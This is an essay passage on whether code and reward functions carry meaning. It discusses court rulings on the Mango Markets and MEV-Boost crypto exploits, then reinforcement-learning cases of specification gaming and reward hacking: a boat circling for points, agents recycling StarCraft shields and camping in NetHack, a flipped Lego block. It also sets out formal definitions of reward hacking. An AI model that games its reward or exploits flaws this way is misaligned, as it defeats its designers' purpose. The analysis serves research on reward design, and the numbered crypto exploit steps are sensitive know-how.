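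In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Avraham Eisenberg of wire fraud and threw out his other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Wire fraud requires a false representation, and prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg made one by clicking "borrow" without intending to repay. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that the function carried an obligation to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Eisenberg also had not lied about the value of his collateral, since the platform measured it automatically.

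This is Rapaport's point about Karel the Robot, whose `turnright` procedure doesn't get its meaning from the English words in its name. But Mango Markets displayed the word "borrow" to people, whereas Karel's programmers give the name to a robot. Prosecutors based an appeal on this difference in a December 2025 brief, arguing that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intent to repay. They added that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also denied that the blockchain made the case special, since banks use programs to approve loans too, and the people who controlled Mango Markets could change or pause its code, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

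Even the original ruling gave the code only limited authority. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functionality could define what its participants might expect of one another. But the court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's code allowed.

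### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

The most recent ruling concerns Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two MIT graduates who took about $25 million from other traders in April 2023. Transactions on Ethereum wait in a public queue until a validator, a computer that checks them, adds a batch to the ledger as a block. Some traders run bots that carry out sandwich attacks, in which the bot finds a large purchase in the queue, buys just before it and sells just after at the higher price.

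BTC-Echo's *Ethereum*, from a German cryptocurrency news site, describes how the brothers trapped these bots:

1. They placed eight large purchases in the queue as bait, timed for when their own validator was due to propose the next block.
2. A validator normally sees a block's contents only after signing a commitment to publish it unchanged. Until then an intermediary called a relay keeps them secret. The brothers signed with deliberately false data, which the relay failed to check, and it released the contents.
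3. Ethereum itself rejected the signed block as invalid, so the brothers could submit another.
4. In the new block they kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own with large sales. The bots drove the price up, the brothers sold to them, and the bots ended up with nearly worthless tokens.

A jury deadlocked on fraud charges in November 2025. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutor Danielle Kudla conceded at a hearing the following year that MEV-Boost, the software the brothers had exploited, had no terms of service. But its specifications listed preventing such tampering as an aim, and its creator, Flashbots, released a fix within 24 hours. By Turner's test, the stated aim and the quick fix are good signs that Flashbots regarded the behaviour as a fault.

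Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether a penalty the brothers had incurred for the invalid signature operated like a rule. Their lawyer answered that it was only a "disincentive". Penalties in reward functions leave the same question open. If a designer subtracts 10 points for breaking a mug, a policy that maximises the return will break one to gain 11 points elsewhere, but the number doesn't show whether the designer would accept that exchange or meant to forbid breakages.

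Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that she found the bait came with no promise to the bots about where it would appear in a block. She also found that prosecutors hadn't shown that a signature was a promise to publish a valid block, rather than a commitment either to publish one or to pay the penalty. According to BTC-Echo, Clarke found that the false data had no influence on what the relay did, because the relay never checked it.

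Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, as quoted in Protos' *Code is Law*, but held that this was not fraud. She relied on the Eisenberg acquittal and described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or even whether it violated laws that prosecutors hadn't invoked, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The Protos headline therefore goes too far in presenting the ruling as a win for "code is law".

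### Reliance and knowledge

The literal reading tends to prevail where people need to rely on exactly what a program does. Search engine operators can't ask millions of website owners what they meant, and traders on Quoine's exchange needed to know that a completed trade was final. For the same reason, Ou wanted the DAO's code to stand. Nobody had a comparable need to rely on the holes in sendmail, because people who used it for email lost nothing when its maintainers closed them.

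The exploiter's knowledge also matters. Morris knew he wasn't using sendmail to deliver mail, and Kennison knew he had no account. But B2C2's programmer hadn't anticipated anyone's mistake, and the company kept the profit.

Knowledge of a program's purpose doesn't explain the two recent acquittals, though. The Peraire-Buenos planned their trades for months, according to prosecutors, and the plan depended on understanding what the relay was for. Their case differs from Morris's mainly in the charge. The statute in his case made authorisation the issue, and a program's intended function is good evidence of what its owner has authorised. Fraud requires a misrepresentation, and someone can defeat a program's purpose without misrepresenting anything.

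This limits how much the cases can settle about meaning. At most, a ruling gives code an authoritative meaning for the parties. The dispute in Clarke's court was over whether the brothers had committed a particular crime, and nobody needed to dispute what the relay's code computed or what Flashbots wanted from it. A conviction on a different charge would not have changed what the code meant. Judges assign responsibility among people, and their decisions can depend on fair warning, the wording of a statute or, as with two of Eisenberg's convictions, the choice of district.

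CoastRunners had no opposing party. The agent had received only observations and reward values, so a judge would have had no exploiter's knowledge to examine. The people whose purpose the agent defeated had chosen the reward themselves.

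## Is a reward function a statement of the goal or a tool for training?

OpenAI's team blamed the reward when the boat circled the lagoon, although the policy steered the boat. Blaming the reward makes sense if the reward function is an intermediate step between the designer's purpose and the policy. The designer states the purpose as a requirement, writes reward code to meet that requirement, and runs a training algorithm that produces the policy.

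| Stage | In CoastRunners | What people judge it by |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A boat that races well | |
| Written requirement | Finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats | The purpose |
| Reward code | The increase in score | The requirement |
| Trained policy | Circle the lagoon and hit three targets | The reward code |

People can judge the reward code by the requirement, and they can use the code to judge policies. A boat that runs into the bank and stays there has a poor policy by the reward's standard, because it earns almost nothing, while the boat in the lagoon has an excellent one. If the team had given the reward final authority, in Turner's sense, they would have had to call the lagoon boat a success. Instead, they judged the reward against the requirement and found fault with it.

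In ordinary software, a client's intention also has to be turned into running code, but a programmer reads the specification and writes code to satisfy it. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm produces the policy by trying out behaviour and reinforcing whatever earns high reward, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward function doesn't affect which behaviour it reinforces.

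### Correctness and pleasantness

Edsger Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, described a program by itself as "no more than half a conjecture". The other half is its specification, and the conjecture is that the program satisfies it. Dijkstra thought a programmer's main task was to prove the conjecture.

Other computer scientists objected that Dijkstra had skipped the hard part, finding a specification worth satisfying. He replied by separating two problems. The *correctness problem* is how to design an engine that meets the specification. The *pleasantness problem* is whether an engine that meets it is the one we want. He wanted the specification to be a firewall between them, so that someone working on one problem could ignore the other.

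CoastRunners passes the first test and fails the second, wherever one puts the firewall. If the specification is "output the increase in score", the engine is the reward code, and it is correct. If the specification is the reward function itself, the engine is the policy. A policy earns more or less reward rather than simply meeting or failing the specification. This one outscored human players, so it was a very good engine by that standard, although nobody on the team wanted it.

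The firewall also has a drawback, because people often discover that a specification is wrong only by running something that satisfies it. OpenAI's team learned about the lagoon this way.

### The assumption that failed

Dijkstra's division doesn't explain how a correct engine comes to be the wrong one. The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a condition that does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, divides the description of a system into three parts:

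- The *requirement* R is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The *environment assertions* E, or domain knowledge, describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- The *specification* S describes what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world.

The developers have succeeded on paper when R follows logically from the other two:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left with no further knowledge of the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

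Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the computer can only switch the motor and read sensors in the shaft. Two facts about the equipment link the computer's actions to the car's position. The sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So if the computer switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

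Suppose the brakes wear and the car rises 11 inches after the motor stops. It halts 2.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip on the way out. The software still satisfies S, but the deduction fails because a statement in E is false.

CoastRunners has the same structure, with training as one of the facts about the world:

1. S: at every step, the code outputs the increase in score.
2. E₁: training on these outputs produces a boat with a high final score.
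3. E₂: a boat with a high final score has raced well.
4. R: the trained boat races well.

If the first three statements are true, so is the fourth. The code satisfied S, and training confirmed E₁. The false statement is E₂, the assumption Clark and Amodei reported that the score would reflect success in the race.

Jackson says that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is installed and running. For a reward function, E₂ therefore has to hold for the boats that training will find. E₂ may have looked safe to anyone who had watched people play, since most people try to win. But training searches for the highest scores it can reach, and in this game the highest scores went to boats for which E₂ was false.

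Designers can repair such a deduction by changing S, for example by rewarding progress along the track. They can also change the world so that E becomes true, by removing the lagoon from the game. Jackson calls this second kind environment engineering and leaves it outside software development. Dharna and colleagues describe a change to S in Pokémon Red. Whidden, who trained the agent, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had already seen, assuming that a new screen meant a new place. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden then required a screen to differ more before it earned a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

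This analysis partly supports both sides of the dispute over meaning. Finding the fault in CoastRunners requires E and R, which are not in the code, so someone who knew only what the reward line computes could not have found it. Zave even says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". But the purpose appears in R and the reward's output in S, and Jackson deliberately separates these so that programmers can reason about the software without mentioning the customer's wishes. He also thinks they differ in precision. Nobody doubts whether someone hit a certain key on a keyboard, he says, but people can doubt whether one car hit another. Similarly, whether the boat raced well is more open to doubt than what it scored.

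### What would it be for a reward to state a goal?

Jackson's S is an instruction for a machine. One could instead regard the reward function as a formal version of R, so that a designer who writes it has thereby stated the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives this idea an exact form for the case where a designer has a purpose for a separate agent. Leaving discounts aside, let Vₙ(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect over its first n steps. The reward expresses the designer's goal if, for any two policies:

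the designer prefers π₁ to π₂ exactly when, from some step N onwards, Vₙ(π₁) > Vₙ(π₂)

Under this definition, a reward function ranks policies, and it states the designer's goal accurately if the designer ranks them the same way. Suppose a racing boat finishes the course with 1,000 points and can earn no more, while the lagoon boat gains 30 points on every circuit. The lagoon boat takes the lead on its 34th circuit and keeps it, so it ranks first by score. OpenAI's team ranked it last or nearly last, so the reward was a false statement of their goal.

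The definition compares policies but doesn't cover how to obtain them, so a reward function could be an accurate statement of the goal and still be useless for training. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by Ascension, which means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect this, so a reward of 1 for Ascension and 0 for everything else would be an exact statement of the goal. But agents almost never ascend, as Dharna and colleagues explain, so they would learn nothing from that reward. Researchers usually train them on the game score, which also counts gold, dead monsters and descent through the levels. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

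### The best reward for a limited learner

NetHack suggests that a designer should choose a reward by what it does to the learner, whether or not it describes the goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They separate the reward function, which drives learning, from a *fitness function*, which measures how well the agent's life went. In their evolutionary setting, fitness does the job of the designer's own measure of success. For a given agent, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

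r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of the agent learning with reward r in an environment drawn at random, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments. Under this formula, r* need not resemble F.

The researchers tested how far the two can differ. Their simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink the agent had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

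| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness doesn't depend on whether the agent is thirsty, yet the best reward is 0.04 lower per step when a hungry agent is also thirsty. The last two rows matter little, because the agent is rarely in either state. Every reward function that beat the best of those based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank far more and didn't eat enough.

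A learner that is rewarded only for eating has to discover that walking to the far corner and drinking will let it eat again later. The penalty gives it a reason to drink straight away. This advantage comes from the agent's limits and should matter less with unlimited time, since the learning method used eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives.

Their other experiment shows a larger gap between reward and fitness. An agent could get food only by opening a box and eating on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness in that time. The best reward still favoured opening boxes. Agents that learned from it were already practised at this when the food arrived, and ate at a nearly constant rate from then on.

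The researchers never offered these rewards as statements of a goal. If they had, the rewards would be wrong, because they imply that thirst is bad in itself and that an empty box is worth opening. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

This is the best case for saying that rewards are tools and state nothing, but it doesn't cover every mismatch between a reward and a purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that the designer can be the one who is limited. It calls the reward the designer writes the *proxy* reward and the one that would capture the purpose the *true* reward, and it considers proxies that differ from the true reward because people make mistakes. The CoastRunners score was a mistake of this kind, whereas the thirst penalty departed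 from the measure of success deliberately, or at least because a search had selected it for its results.

### Where the goal goes instead

If the reward doesn't state the goal, something else has to, or nobody could say which reward is best. A recent version of the problem makes this explicit. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, start from an instruction I, such as a sentence in English, and look for the reward function R* that satisfies:

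R* ∈ argmax over R of Score(Learn(Env, R), I)

A learning algorithm takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. A score function then compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. R* is any reward function whose resulting policy gets the highest score.

The instruction and the score function specify the goal here, and the reward is only an input to training. Two rewards that train the same policy get the same score, even if they never output the same number, and one reward can get different scores with different learners. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, credit Singh and colleagues with the shift to treating the reward as something to search for instead of a fixed part of the problem. They add that in many later methods a person serves as the fitness function by judging the policy. OpenAI's team did this informally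 when they watched the boat and knew that something was wrong.

Lee and colleagues automate the search for a reward function. Over five rounds, a model that can interpret both images and text writes several candidate rewards, trains a policy on each in simulation, watches videos of the results and revises the best candidate. In one task, the instruction is for a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revised its rewards using only numerical results, found a reward that led the robot to throw the package to the target. The new method's reward led it to push the package. The benchmark's test counts a throw as a success because it checks only where the package ends up.

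The formula moves the pleasantness problem to an earlier step without removing it. In these experiments another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the videos matched the instructions, and its ratings could be wrong too. The instruction could also be wrong, if the customer had forgotten to mention that the package was fragile.

### Shaping without changing the goal

Designers have long added extra rewards to speed up learning. The mathematics of when this is safe shows which part of a reward is purely a tool. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). Klassen quotes their account of the first attempts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent received a reward whenever it headed for the goal and no penalty when it turned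 back, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

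F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. To see what the extra reward does over a whole episode, add it up with the discounts included:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last, so after n steps the total is:

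γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer gives the final state a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, the result is the same as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first term shrinks towards 0. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so the extra reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which are best, therefore stays the same.

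The same holds for single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With the extra reward, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

An example adapted from Klassen's slides has four places in a row, A to D, followed by a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move from D to the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The designer wants the agent to learn sooner that it should move towards the goal, and considers two changes. The first is a bonus of 3 for each forward move between A and D. The second is a potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for the goal.

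| Reward | A straight to the goal | One step forward and back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| With bonus | 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| With potential | 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

With the bonus, the agent gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, so it does best by never finishing. With the potential, stepping forward immediately adds 2, which is the encouragement the designer wanted, but stepping back subtracts 4. The last move adds only 91 because reaching the goal subtracts D's potential of 9. Both totals in the bottom row equal those of the original reward.

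When γ is 1, any loop that returns the agent to the same state earns Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 from the potential term. When γ is below 1, the terms within one loop may not cancel exactly, but the total for the episode is still −Φ(s₀), so looping brings no advantage.

The CoastRunners line subtracts an old value from a new one, as a potential term does, but it isn't a potential term, because a potential depends only on the state and the score depends on the boat's history. Suppose each target is worth 100 points. A boat that enters the lagoon with 1,200 points has 1,500 after one lap and 1,800 after two. Each lap earns it 300 points, even though it returns to the same place with the same targets in front of it. If the score counted as part of the state, the boat would never return to the same state, but the final state would need a potential of 0. The game would then have to subtract every point at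 the end, so all policies would have the same return.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards that isn't based on a potential may make a worse policy the best one. The exceptions are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to them. If the target points were a shaping reward, as DeepMind's retelling has it, they weren't based on a potential and so weren't guaranteed to preserve the best policies. Adding a potential-based reward couldn't have fixed the benchmark, because it would have preserved circling as the boat's best policy if it was already the best.

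A potential term therefore doesn't change what the agent should ultimately do. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that one can even remove it from the reward. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of Q(s, a) for each action, starting from arbitrary guesses. A learner that starts with the potentials added to those guesses makes the same updates as one that receives the extra reward. Few people would call a learner's initial guesses a statement of its designer's goal, and the potential term has the same effect on learning as a change to those guesses.

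The theorem guarantees which policies are best, but not how soon a learner finds them. The gain in speed can be small on a simulated or real robot with many joints. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in learning speed on a humanoid, although the potential terms were much less sensitive to changes in scale than ordinary shaping was.

### Many computations, many purposes

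These results separate computation from purpose in both directions. The original reward and the one with potentials give different outputs for the step from A to B, −1 and 2, so a defender of the no-gap view has to say that they differ in content. But they have the same best policies, and a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal could use either. Potentials are only one way to produce such pairs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

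One computation can also serve several purposes. A team trying to set a record score in CoastRunners, or a researcher collecting examples of odd behaviour, could have written the same reward function as OpenAI, trained the same policy and been pleased to see the boat circle in the lagoon for points.

This doesn't refute the view that a reward function means its purpose, because words behave in a similar way. "Sofa" and "couch" share a meaning, and "bank" has at least two. But "bank" has only a few senses in English, and a reader can usually tell which one is meant from the rest of the sentence. The rules of Python don't limit what people may want a subtraction for. If the purpose is part of the meaning, that part doesn't come from the language at all, and two teams that use identical files for different purposes have written different things. It is simpler to say that they wrote the same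 thing and used it for different purposes.

### A tool can fail

If a reward function is a tool and states nothing, it can't be false, but it can still be faulty, because a tool can fail to perform its function, like Turner's kettle that doesn't boil water. The function of a reward is to lead a particular learner, in a particular environment, to a policy that serves the designer's purpose. The CoastRunners reward failed to do that, so OpenAI was right to call it faulty, and that judgment doesn't depend on any claim about what the code means.

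A reward can be a good tool for training but a poor statement of the goal, or the reverse. In the experiment with food and water, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise describes the measure of success perfectly, but Singh and colleagues found that rewards of this kind did very badly. The reward that penalised thirst did best, although it misdescribed the measure. The CoastRunners reward fails both as a statement and as a tool, so that example makes the distinction easy to overlook.

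Whether a reward function is a good training tool also depends on the learning algorithm. With an algorithm too weak to discover the lagoon, the same score might have produced a passable racing boat, and the team might have gone on thinking it was a good reward. The score would then have stopped working as a tool when the team switched to a better algorithm, even though its code hadn't changed. As a statement about which boats are best, the score would have been wrong with either algorithm.

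OpenAI probably used the score in both ways. The game was part of a benchmark for measuring how well different systems race, so the score was presumably meant to measure the boat's performance as well as train it. Using the score as a measure involves the claim that a boat with more points races better. The people who chose the measure made that claim, which isn't part of the subtraction. If they had looked only at the results without watching the boat, they would have concluded that it raced better than human players.

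## Is specification gaming a literal reading of the reward function?

AI researchers call what the CoastRunners boat did *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to the myth of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food.

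The words "literal" and "reading" don't fit the recorded cases of specification gaming very well, and the comparison with Midas's wish depends on both. The comparison implies that a reward function, like the wish, has two senses, and that an agent games its reward by reading it too literally and so picking the wrong one. This would support the purpose view, because a reading can only be wrong if there is also a right one.

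In Krakovna and colleagues' main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking the red block raises its bottom face, but so does turning it upside down on the table, and the agent did that instead.

### Shields in StarCraft and monsters in NetHack

Dharna and colleagues sort such failures into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the rules but scores well by doing something the designers didn't want. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, so the agent can exploit a bug or omission to bypass the task.

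Their StarCraft case belongs to the first kind. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of battles from the war game StarCraft II, with a separate learning agent for each unit in an army. They rewarded the agents for the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. Units of the Protoss race regain their shields over time. The trained agents let those shields recover and attacked again instead of destroying the units when they had the chance.

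Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. The agents earn 150 for destroying it at once. If they instead knock down the shield ten times, letting it recharge after each attack, they earn 500 and the enemy still has all its hit points. This works because the reward counts losses but not recoveries. If it also subtracted a point for each shield point regained, every full cycle would add up to zero.

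After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator, which is a failure of the second kind. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define a task together. For example, the designers could have solved the shield problem by changing the reward or by stopping the shields from regenerating.

Dharna and colleagues remark that the NetHack agents that camped in the early levels did not know their behaviour was undesirable. The agents maximised the feedback they received, and the failure was in using the score as a substitute for progress through the dungeon.

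In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. Both games fit this pattern. Damage is a means of winning a battle, and killing monsters helps a NetHack player survive the descent. A human player who knows this stops collecting points once they no longer help. The reward code contains only the points and doesn't mark them as a means.

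### Why the definition needs a second reward function

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the return that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the return it can expect under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ such that:

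J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. Usually one is the designer's proxy reward and the other is the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the owner prefers the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any plan with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain for the owner.

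This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen but tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, and attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy now gives the first policy the higher value, while the owner prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

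The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) Fπ(s, a)

Fπ(s, a) counts how often policy π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted, and a policy's return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards R(s, a). If two reward functions weight the counts differently and policies can vary continuously, some small trade always raises one sum and lowers the other. In the table, the second policy gives up half of its attic cleaning to clean a whole kitchen. Such trades exist even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, because those sets also contain open sets.

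Reward hacking is easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case, for any reward function, there is another that is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

With so strict a definition, nearly every practical reward function is hackable, so the label doesn't identify the cases in which something has gone wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this. A dishwashing robot's reward might rank some policy that solves climate change below one that washes the dishes, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions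 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking then occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

J_true(π_best by proxy) < J_true(π_reference)

This is closer to how people use the word. For a racing game, the reference might be ordinary human play, where players who score high presumably also race well.

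Both definitions compare the proxy with a second reward function, which the proxy's code doesn't contain. Someone who had only the StarCraft damage formula could work out that cycling the shields earns a high reward, but not whether it counts as gaming. In a test environment, researchers can supply the second function themselves, as Leike and colleagues did with their hidden performance score. Outside test environments, the second function is an idealisation of what the designers want.

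Swapping J₁ and J₂ leaves the formal definition unchanged, so it doesn't identify which function is the proxy. For a NetHack player who wants only a record score, an agent that hurried down through the dungeon would be the one pursuing the wrong goal. Mathematics can be used to prove that the two functions disagree, but a person has to decide which one has authority, as Raymond Turner argued for programs and their specifications.

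Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum of surprising solutions. Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, is at the other end. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two. Both are unexpected ways to earn a high reward, and people welcome Move 37 because it is what they wanted. Researchers who only want to know how good a learning algorithm is may welcome the flipped block too.

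When an agent exploits a faulty simulator, the second function can be the same reward function applied in a different world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment *exploitable* if one reward function ranks some pair of policies one way in the first model and the opposite way in the second. One of Feldt's aircraft controllers is an example, because it braked with enormous force, which scored almost perfectly in the simulator but would have scored terribly on a real deck. The paper proves that every case of exploitation also yields a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse, which is another sign that Dharna and colleagues' two kinds overlap. The code alone can't reveal this problem either, because the comparison requires a real aircraft carrier or an accurate model of one.

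### Is code literal in the way a sentence is?

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Literal Meaning* (1978) that even the literal meaning of an ordinary sentence applies only against unstated background assumptions. He imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and being served one encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic, or one that is a mile wide. The words of the order don't rule out either, but Searle is inclined to say that the restaurant has not carried out the order, even though he meant every word literally.

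A customer could try adding "not in plastic, and small enough to eat", but Searle thought such a list would have no end, and that each addition would depend on further assumptions. Without those assumptions, there may be no definite condition for the world to satisfy. "The cat is on the mat" is clear enough at home. But if the cat and the mat were touching while floating in outer space, there would be no gravity to determine which was on top, so it would be unclear whether the cat was on the mat or under it.

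Other philosophers defend a thinner notion of literal meaning. *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), by Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, presumably implies that the hamburger in plastic satisfies the literal content of the order, and that its absurdity comes from what the customer was trying to get across. If Searle is right, though, the order read literally is already for an edible hamburger, so the one in plastic doesn't satisfy it.

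Code also depends on background assumptions. The output of a division depends on the version of Python, and the output of a subtraction can depend on how the machine stores numbers. But programmers can write down most of these assumptions, and then each input has a definite output. Searle denied that anyone could do the same for the assumptions behind a hamburger order.

Reward designers also make unstated assumptions, like the diner who assumes a hamburger won't be a mile wide. Anyone who rewards damage in StarCraft assumes that damage brings victory closer, and may never have put this into words. Krakovna and colleagues note that such assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer. A mile-wide hamburger doesn't fulfil the order, so the diner's assumption affects what counts as obeying it. The StarCraft designer's assumption affects whether the reward is useful, but not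 what the formula outputs. If the shields regenerate, damaging them may not bring victory closer, but the formula still returns 50 for 50 lost shield points.

So code is literal in a stronger sense than English. This makes "literal" a reasonable word for the reward's output, as in Grimmelmann's literal functional meaning, but a misleading one for the agent's mistake. Even a strictly literal reading of "put the red block on the blue block" rules out flipping the red block over where it lies. The agent satisfied a different condition, about the height of one of the block's faces, which the researchers had substituted for the request. Any mistake in translating the words into code was made by the researchers before training started.

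### Does the policy read the reward?

An agent that takes its reward literally would at least have to take it in. The AI researcher Alex Turner (not the philosopher Raymond Turner) disputes a common picture of how this happens in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He is writing about policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly according to how well its actions turned out. In one of the simplest, called REINFORCE, the update for a single action is:

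change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. G is the return that followed the action, and α is a small constant that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction in which to change θ so that action a becomes more likely in state s. A large positive return makes the action much more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

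The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The policy takes a state and produces an action, and in the basic set-up it receives neither the reward nor the reward code. Reward changes the policy from outside, which Alex Turner compares to chiselling grooves into it.

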